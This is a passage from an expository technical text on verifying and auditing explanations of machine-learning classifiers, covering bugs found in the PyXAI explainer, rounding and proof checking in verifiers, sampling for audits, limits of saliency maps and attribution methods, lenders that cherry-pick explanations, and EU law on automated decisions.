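### Errors in PyXAI

All of this assumes that the verifier's answers are right. Huang, Izza and colleagues tested that assumption for PyXAI in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025). They checked whether PyXAI's explanations of tree models were sufficient and, if so, minimal. They also checked whether the changes listed in its contrastive explanations could alter the prediction and whether all of them were necessary. They reported several kinds of failure.

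In PyXAI's *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, the developers admitted that the program mishandled tied votes among the trees of a two-class random forest. Suppose the lender used a forest of four trees and refused applicants when the vote was tied. A program that counted ties as approvals would accept a set of features as an explanation for approval even if it guaranteed only two votes to approve, although the forest would refuse some of the applicants who match it. This kind of error made some of PyXAI's explanations insufficient.

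The developers say these cases are not very frequent and expect them to be rarer in forests with more trees. They have fixed the error. The verifier encoding in the 2019 tests avoided the problem by treating any tie as a failure, which can make an explanation longer but never insufficient.

They attribute the far more numerous complaints about minimality to a difference in definitions. Their example is a forest that classifies patients as eligible for a medication if they are older than 5 and either are no older than 30 or have not had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated patient of 25, Huang and colleagues would accept only one minimal explanation, that the patient's age is 25. PyXAI builds explanations from the forest's conditions and gives two: the patient is older than 5 and no older than 30, or the patient is older than 5 and unvaccinated.

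The definition of a sufficient set used so far holds whole features at the instance's values. Under it, listing both age and vaccination is redundant, because age is enough. But PyXAI's second explanation also covers an unvaccinated patient of 60, whom "age is 25" does not. The developers add that a doctor who knows the medication is unsafe for children would spot the mistake in "older than 5" but would learn nothing from "age is 25". They have a good case. Both kinds of explanation can be correct, so a user has to know which kind the program returns before calling one redundant.

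Their defence of the contrastive explanations is weaker. Huang and colleagues reported that, for another random forest, PyXAI had returned a false contrastive explanation, that raising the first feature above 6.5 could change the prediction. The developers reply that PyXAI gives a correct explanation, a change to the seventh feature, when it uses a domain theory. This is a set of rules that relate a forest's conditions to each other, such as "anyone older than 30 is also older than 5" in the medication example. They say the theory is crucial for correct answers and the study should have used it.

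Without the theory, the solver can consider impossible inputs, such as a patient who is older than 30 but not older than 5. A sufficient set that holds even for impossible inputs also holds for possible ones, so leaving the theory out can make it longer than necessary but not wrong. A contrastive explanation is correct only if a possible input with a different prediction exists. If PyXAI is run without the theory, it can therefore return a wrong contrastive explanation, because the input with the different prediction may be an impossible patient.

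Both groups have a stake in the dispute. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, two of the study's co-authors, develop their own logic-based explainers, and the PyXAI developers were defending their software. But the tie-break error is an error under either group's definitions, and it persisted in a program promoted as giving provably correct explanations.

According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, versions of PyXAI before 2.0.0 gave incorrect predictions and explanations for models trained with XGBoost versions newer than 1.7.3. XGBoost adds a starting value to the sum of its trees, and newer versions store that value differently. PyXAI 2.0.0 also fixed how it reads certain features in models from LightGBM, another program for boosted trees.

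A wrong base score can change a prediction, as the model of three small trees from *adult* shows. The trees' contributions for the married salesman add up to 0.1642, so the model predicts a high income. With a base score of 0.45, XGBoost would add ln(0.45/0.55), about −0.2007, which makes the total −0.0365 and the prediction a low income. A solver that left out the base score would correctly prove which features guarantee a high income, but the proof would apply to a different model from the one in use. PyXAI's predictions were wrong too, so a user could have caught the error by comparing them with XGBoost's on a few hundred rows.

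### Rounding

Verifying a ReLU network requires arithmetic on real numbers, which solvers such as Marabou usually do with a limited number of digits. They also accept an equation as satisfied if its two sides differ by less than a small tolerance. A solver may therefore miss a counterexample in which another class beats the predicted one by less than the rounding error. Voting forests and binarized networks mostly avoid this problem because they can be described by counts, which a SAT solver can reason about without decimals.

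Exact arithmetic would not fully solve this, because the deployed network also rounds. In the 32-bit arithmetic common for neural networks, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, although the exact answer is 1. Errors in real networks are normally far smaller, but the order of the additions and the hardware can still change the result slightly. So a property proved for the exact network may not hold for the program that runs.

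A verifier could reason about the rounded arithmetic itself, but that is harder still. Wurm cites a proof that checking a network in such arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the condition is written in terms of the numbers' individual bits. Researchers believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than coNP-complete ones.

A precaution that takes less computation is to require a margin. The tester checks whether a rival class can come within, say, 0.001 of the predicted class's score, rather than whether it can win. If it can't, and the total rounding error is smaller than this margin, the set is also sufficient for the deployed network.

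### Proofs that a second program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it. If the verifier reports that none exists, the user has to trust the verifier unless it also produces a proof. SAT solvers have long produced such proofs, and Wu and colleagues describe how Marabou does so for neural networks.

The two-input network used earlier to show the weakness of gradients gives a short example. Its score is 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁) + 0.1·x₂, and the prediction is positive above 0.5. To prove that x₁ = 2 is sufficient, Marabou has to show that no x₂ between 0 and 2 brings the score s down to 0.5 or less. Its proof would be a tree with one branch for each state of the ReLU neuron:

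- If the neuron is on, 1 − x₁ must be at least 0, but it is −1.
- If the neuron is off, s − 0.1·x₂ = 1. Since s is at most 0.5 and x₂ is at least 0, the left side is at most 0.5, so the equation cannot hold.

At the end of each branch, the proof gives multipliers for the constraints that make them add up to an impossible equation. Finding these multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker can therefore be a much simpler program than the verifier, and errors in it are easier to rule out.

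Marabou's checker runs automatically when the verifier is in proof-producing mode and reports that no counterexample exists. In 2024, a formally verified checker that used precise arithmetic was still under development. Verification was also slower in this mode, which did not yet support some of Marabou's features, including solving parts of a query in parallel. This is a serious drawback because explanations of image classifiers already take a long time to compute.

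A proof of this kind covers only the formula that the verifier received. Checking such proofs would not have caught the errors in PyXAI's explanations of newer XGBoost models, because the solver's reasoning was sound but the formula described the wrong model. Each proof also covers only one query, so certifying a minimal set requires a proof that the final set is sufficient and a confirmed counterexample for every feature in it.

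Researchers have begun to certify whole explanations, but *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that the first such work dealt only with monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value can never lower the predicted class. The lender's model is monotonic because high income, low debt and long employment can only help an applicant. The program can check an explanation of such a model with one evaluation instead of a solver. To test {income, debt}, it gives the applicant the worst value of every other feature, here the shortest employment. If the model still approves her, no other values of those features can change the decision.

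## What can an auditor conclude from a heuristic explanation?

Auditors usually care about sufficiency because it helps them answer other questions. An auditor may want to know whether a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity affected a decision, or whether the reason a lender gave also holds for similar people. She may also suspect that the model relies on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. A verifier can help with all of these questions, but its results are easy to overinterpret, even when it makes no errors and everyone agrees on the domain.

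### What each test result establishes

If an explanation is insufficient, the prediction also depends on at least one feature the explanation doesn't list. The counterexample matches the instance on every listed feature, so the different prediction must come from the unlisted features.

The counterexample may differ from the instance in several features, and the verifier doesn't show which of them matter. To find out, the auditor can change the instance into the counterexample one feature at a time and run the model after each change. For the pit viper and the toad, the prediction changes only once she has removed both the tail and the venom, so if she tries only one order, she will blame only the one she removes last.

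If an explanation is sufficient, everyone in the domain who matches it gets the same prediction. The reason therefore holds for similar people, as long as "similar" means matching on the listed features. A sufficient explanation may still list features that the model doesn't use, so an explanation that includes sex doesn't show that sex affects the prediction.

If a minimal sufficient set for a man's loan approval includes sex, the model decides differently for two possible applicants who differ only in sex. Without sex, the set is insufficient, so the model must refuse some possible woman who matches the man on the set's other features. If the auditor changes only her sex in the record, the record matches the whole set and the model has to approve it.

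This argument works over the whole feature space but can fail when background knowledge excludes some inputs. If the man's set also lists "husband", the rules may allow only the changed record, in which case the refused woman is an impossible input.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| insufficient | some unlisted feature can change the prediction | which one, and whether it affects any real person |
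| sufficient | everyone in the domain who matches gets the same prediction | whether the listed features matter, and how the model treats everyone else |
| minimal sufficient, whole feature space | each listed feature can change the prediction for some input | whether another minimal set lists different features |
| no answer in time | nothing | everything |

### A lender that favours group A

An explanation can be proven minimal and still not reveal discrimination. Suppose every applicant belongs to group A or group B, and a lender's model approves anyone with a high income, as well as anyone in group A with low debt.

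| Income | Debt | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | approved | approved |
| high | high | approved | approved |
| low | low | approved | refused |
| low | high | refused | refused |

An applicant from group A has a high income and low debt. Her approval has two minimal sufficient sets, {income} and {group A, low debt}. As with the guarantor, a solver returns one or the other depending on the order in which it tries to drop features.

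The model treats the groups differently when income and debt are both low, but an auditor who sees only {income} might conclude that group plays no part in the lender's decisions. She could make this mistake even though the explanation is sufficient, minimal and as short as possible. Changing only this applicant's group would not reveal the difference, because the applicant's high income guarantees approval.

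The auditor would learn more from a refused applicant in group B with a low income and low debt. The only minimal sufficient set for this refusal is {low income, group B}. Low debt is not in the set because the model refuses low-income applicants from group B whatever their debt.

She can also skip explanations and use the verifier to search directly for two inputs that differ only in group and get different predictions. The formula for this search contains two copies of the model's constraints, with every feature except group set equal across the copies. Here the solver would return the two applicants with low income and low debt. If the formula had no solution, the auditor would know that changing the group entry never changes a decision, which no single sufficient explanation could show.

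Even that result would not rule out discrimination through a proxy, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. This might happen in the census model of three small trees from Yu and colleagues. The married salesman's only minimal sufficient set leaves out sex but includes his relationship entry, "husband", which reveals his sex. Relationship may matter only because other entries, such as "not in family", change the prediction, so the auditor would have to compare husbands with otherwise similar wives to learn whether the model favours husbands.

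### How many explanations to check

One explanation says little about a model that decides thousands of cases, so an auditor might check a random sample. If 1% of the explanations were insufficient, the chance of finding no failure among 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If all 300 explanations pass, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so she would need about 3,000 explanations, all passing, to bring it down to 0.1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

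At the slowest average speed in the 2019 tests of boosted trees, 300 checks would take less than seven minutes. The auditor has to count any check the verifier doesn't finish in time as a possible failure. With 15 of these among the 300, the bound rises to nearly 8%.

The bound applies only to the model she tested, the domain of the check and the population she sampled from. If the lender retrains the model, she has to start again. She also learns little from the bound about small groups. A group that makes up 1% of customers has a 5% chance of not appearing in the sample, and every explanation given to its members could be insufficient. To get a 1% bound for each group, she needs 300 explanations from each.

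A perfect score doesn't make the model fair, because the lender that favours group A could give 300 sufficient explanations in a row.

### What access the auditor needs

An auditor who can only run the model can refute an explanation by finding one input that matches it but gets a different prediction. In practice she can't prove an explanation, because the model could make an exception for any matching input she hasn't tried. If 12 features are free and each takes five values, she would need about 244 million queries to check one explanation. A verifier avoids these queries only because it has the model's internals as constraints.

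If the lender supplies those internals, she also has to confirm that they describe the model that makes the real decisions. She can run the supplied model and the deployed one on the same few hundred records and compare their predictions, which would catch large discrepancies but not rare ones.

An auditor who sees only past decisions and their explanations is in the weakest position. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) concludes that such audits are impossible in typical settings with many features, because each explanation covers only a small region around one person. If a rule covers one person in 10,000 and the auditor has 1,000 records, she will probably find nobody else to test it on. The paper also proves that auditing becomes possible when the regions are reasonably large.

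This gives short rules an advantage in an audit. The explanation {income} applies to every high-income customer, so refusing one of them refutes it. Many of the short rules that Anchors returns would fail a verifier's test, but their breadth also makes it easier for an outsider to find counterexamples.

### Can explanations reveal a spurious cue?

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues used explanations to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) tests whether explanations also reveal a cue that nobody has thought of.

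They planted cues in the training images for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. One cue was a hospital tag pasted onto all the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The others were a striped pattern and a blurred background. A model counted as relying on a cue if adding that cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to the class associated with the cue. A model counted as clean if fewer than 10% switched, for every cue.

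They then compared each model's saliency map with an ideal map that marks only the cue. On their similarity score, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for images with the hospital tag.

| Method | Hand, model uses tag | Hand, clean model | Knee, model uses tag | Knee, clean model | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
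| plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the model used it, but they marked it almost as strongly when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient's map was even closer to the ideal for the clean model than for the model that used the tag. An auditor who sees the tag highlighted therefore has little reason to conclude that the model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

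Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' maps on ordinary images without the tag, the only kind an auditor would have if she didn't know about the cue. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation, so its maps gave little warning. It was only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods, but an auditor has no clean model to compare with, and two clean models might also have different maps.

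In a second experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. They saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. Among participants who got no warning about spurious cues, the median rating for a model that relied on such a cue was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. So explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but the typical participant did not reject the model.

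With a warning, the median fell to 2 only for TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names. It stayed at 3 for SmoothGrad and 4 for the control group. These results don't cover LIME or Anchors. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues after all.

An auditor who already suspects a cue can add it to ordinary images and count how many predictions switch, as Adebayo and colleagues did to classify their models. This requires only queries. Without a suspicion, she can't learn what to look for from either this test or a verifier. A verifier searching the whole feature space could find a counterexample to an explanation of an X-ray prediction, but it might be an image of random static rather than one with a hospital tag.

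### What attributions can say about a model

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients have a more general weakness. Both methods are complete, meaning that the numbers they assign to features add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's number depends only on its own effect.

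Suppose a lender's score depends only on income. An applicant scores 0.6 and the average customer scores 0.5, so SHAP gives income +0.1. SHAP would give the same value whether a slightly higher income raised or lowered her score, as long as the scores of customers with very different incomes kept the average at 0.5. She therefore can't tell from the +0.1 whether earning slightly more would help her.

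The theorem extends this to any two ways a model could behave near the instance, provided the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. Any procedure that uses only the attribution to decide between the two behaviours does no better in the worst case than random guessing. If it is guaranteed to detect one of them 80% of the time, then for some models it will also raise a false alarm at least 80% of the time.

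The group A lender shows a similar gap. If all eight possible applicants are equally likely, SHAP gives the approved applicant 5/24 for income and 1/12 each for group and debt. The 1/12 for group correctly suggests that group matters somewhere in the model, which the sufficient set {income} doesn't show. But it doesn't mean that changing her group would have changed her decision.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a theorem about the worst case might not matter for real models. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 test examples per dataset. They tested whether the attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether they could identify the features to which the output was most sensitive when each changed by up to 10% of its range.

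SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to guessing. LIME's better results fit its purpose, since both questions concern small changes near the instance. Bilodeau and colleagues caution that a user can't know in advance whether a method will work for a given task.

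They suggest running the model many times on altered inputs instead. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect the effect of a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. As with refuting an explanation by queries, a change that the auditor observes proves that the watermark has an effect, while a failure to observe one is only evidence that it has none.

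Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a related result that covers Anchors. They start with all the models the auditor considers possible that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also give the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are less flexible as a group, meaning less able to fit random labels.

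If the auditor allows for decision trees of any depth, an anchor with a precision below 1 is not informative. A deep enough tree can put each person on any finite list into a tiny leaf of their own and give each leaf any label. These leaves hardly affect precision, so an anchor with a precision of 0.95 rules out no pattern of decisions on the list. If a verifier proves that the precision is 1, the anchor becomes informative, because everyone who matches it must get the same prediction.

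The result depends on how little the auditor knows about the model. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP values and ordinary anchors are informative for trees of limited depth, so an auditor who knows that the lender uses a few shallow trees can learn something from these explanations. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could publish such limits, or state a region around the instance in which the explanation stays stable. The auditor would then need to check those claims.

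*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. The paper applies this result to fairness audits. If ethnicity and postcode are strongly correlated, for example, retraining a model could reverse their ranks without changing its accuracy. An auditor who relies on the ranking might then reach a different verdict on a model that makes nearly the same decisions.

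### When the lender chooses the explanation

An auditor's job is harder when the lender has something to hide. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute over a refused loan. A lender in a dispute wants an explanation that nobody can contest. To find one, it can choose the explanation method and its settings, the data that methods such as SHAP use for comparison, and even which of several accurate models to deploy.

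Their experiments show how much these choices matter:

- On the German credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would alter the decision, such as a higher income.
- Fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations for a boosted tree model of a typical person also worked for a logistic regression model.
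- On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed.
- On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same type of classifier trained on random labels.

A verifier doesn't remove this freedom. The group A lender can explain the approval with {income} or with {group A, low debt}, and it will naturally prefer {income}. The auditor can verify {income} and still miss what the lender left out. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a similar example with a 25-year-old who earns €25,000. The decision would change if this person earned €40,000 more and were ten years older, but also if they were 45 years older on the same income. A provider that shows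 only the first option hides that age alone can change the decision.

Models can also be built to produce harmless-looking explanations, as Slack and others showed in 2020.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. She could, for example, compare approval rates across groups on data she chooses. This would work well for the group A lender, because trying both groups with each combination of income and debt takes only eight queries.

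Bordt and colleagues' claim that explanations are useless once the examiner has query access is too strong if it includes explanations she computes herself. A model with 50 features has too many combinations of feature values to try them all, and a counterexample or an attribution can suggest where to look. They partly allow for this, since they accept that her tests may resemble explanation algorithms as long as she designs and runs them.

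### What the law asks for

The European legal provisions that Bordt and colleagues describe give people some rights to information about automated decisions, but they set no test of accuracy for explanations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that make fully automated decisions with significant effects on people to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The people affected can also contest such a decision and ask for a human to intervene. An explicit right to an explanation appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't legally binding in the way the articles are. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, and court rulings since then may have made these duties stricter.

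The EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when they wrote, goes further. Günther and colleagues cite its Article 86 as an example of an existing legal right to an explanation, although lawyers still disagree about how to interpret such rights.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that data protection laws typically offer weak guarantees because they don't require an explanation to be faithful to the model. A lender could send an applicant LIME's top features even if a verifier would reject them, and she would have no way of knowing. Requiring sufficiency would be one way to define faithfulness precisely, but the group A lender could meet that requirement by answering {income}. A regulator worried about discrimination would need to require the direct test for pairs of applicants who differ only in group, along with a check for proxies.

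Another option is to require models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes these models as fully auditable and recommends testing claims about their accuracy. Anyone who reads the group A lender's two rules can see that group affects its decisions.
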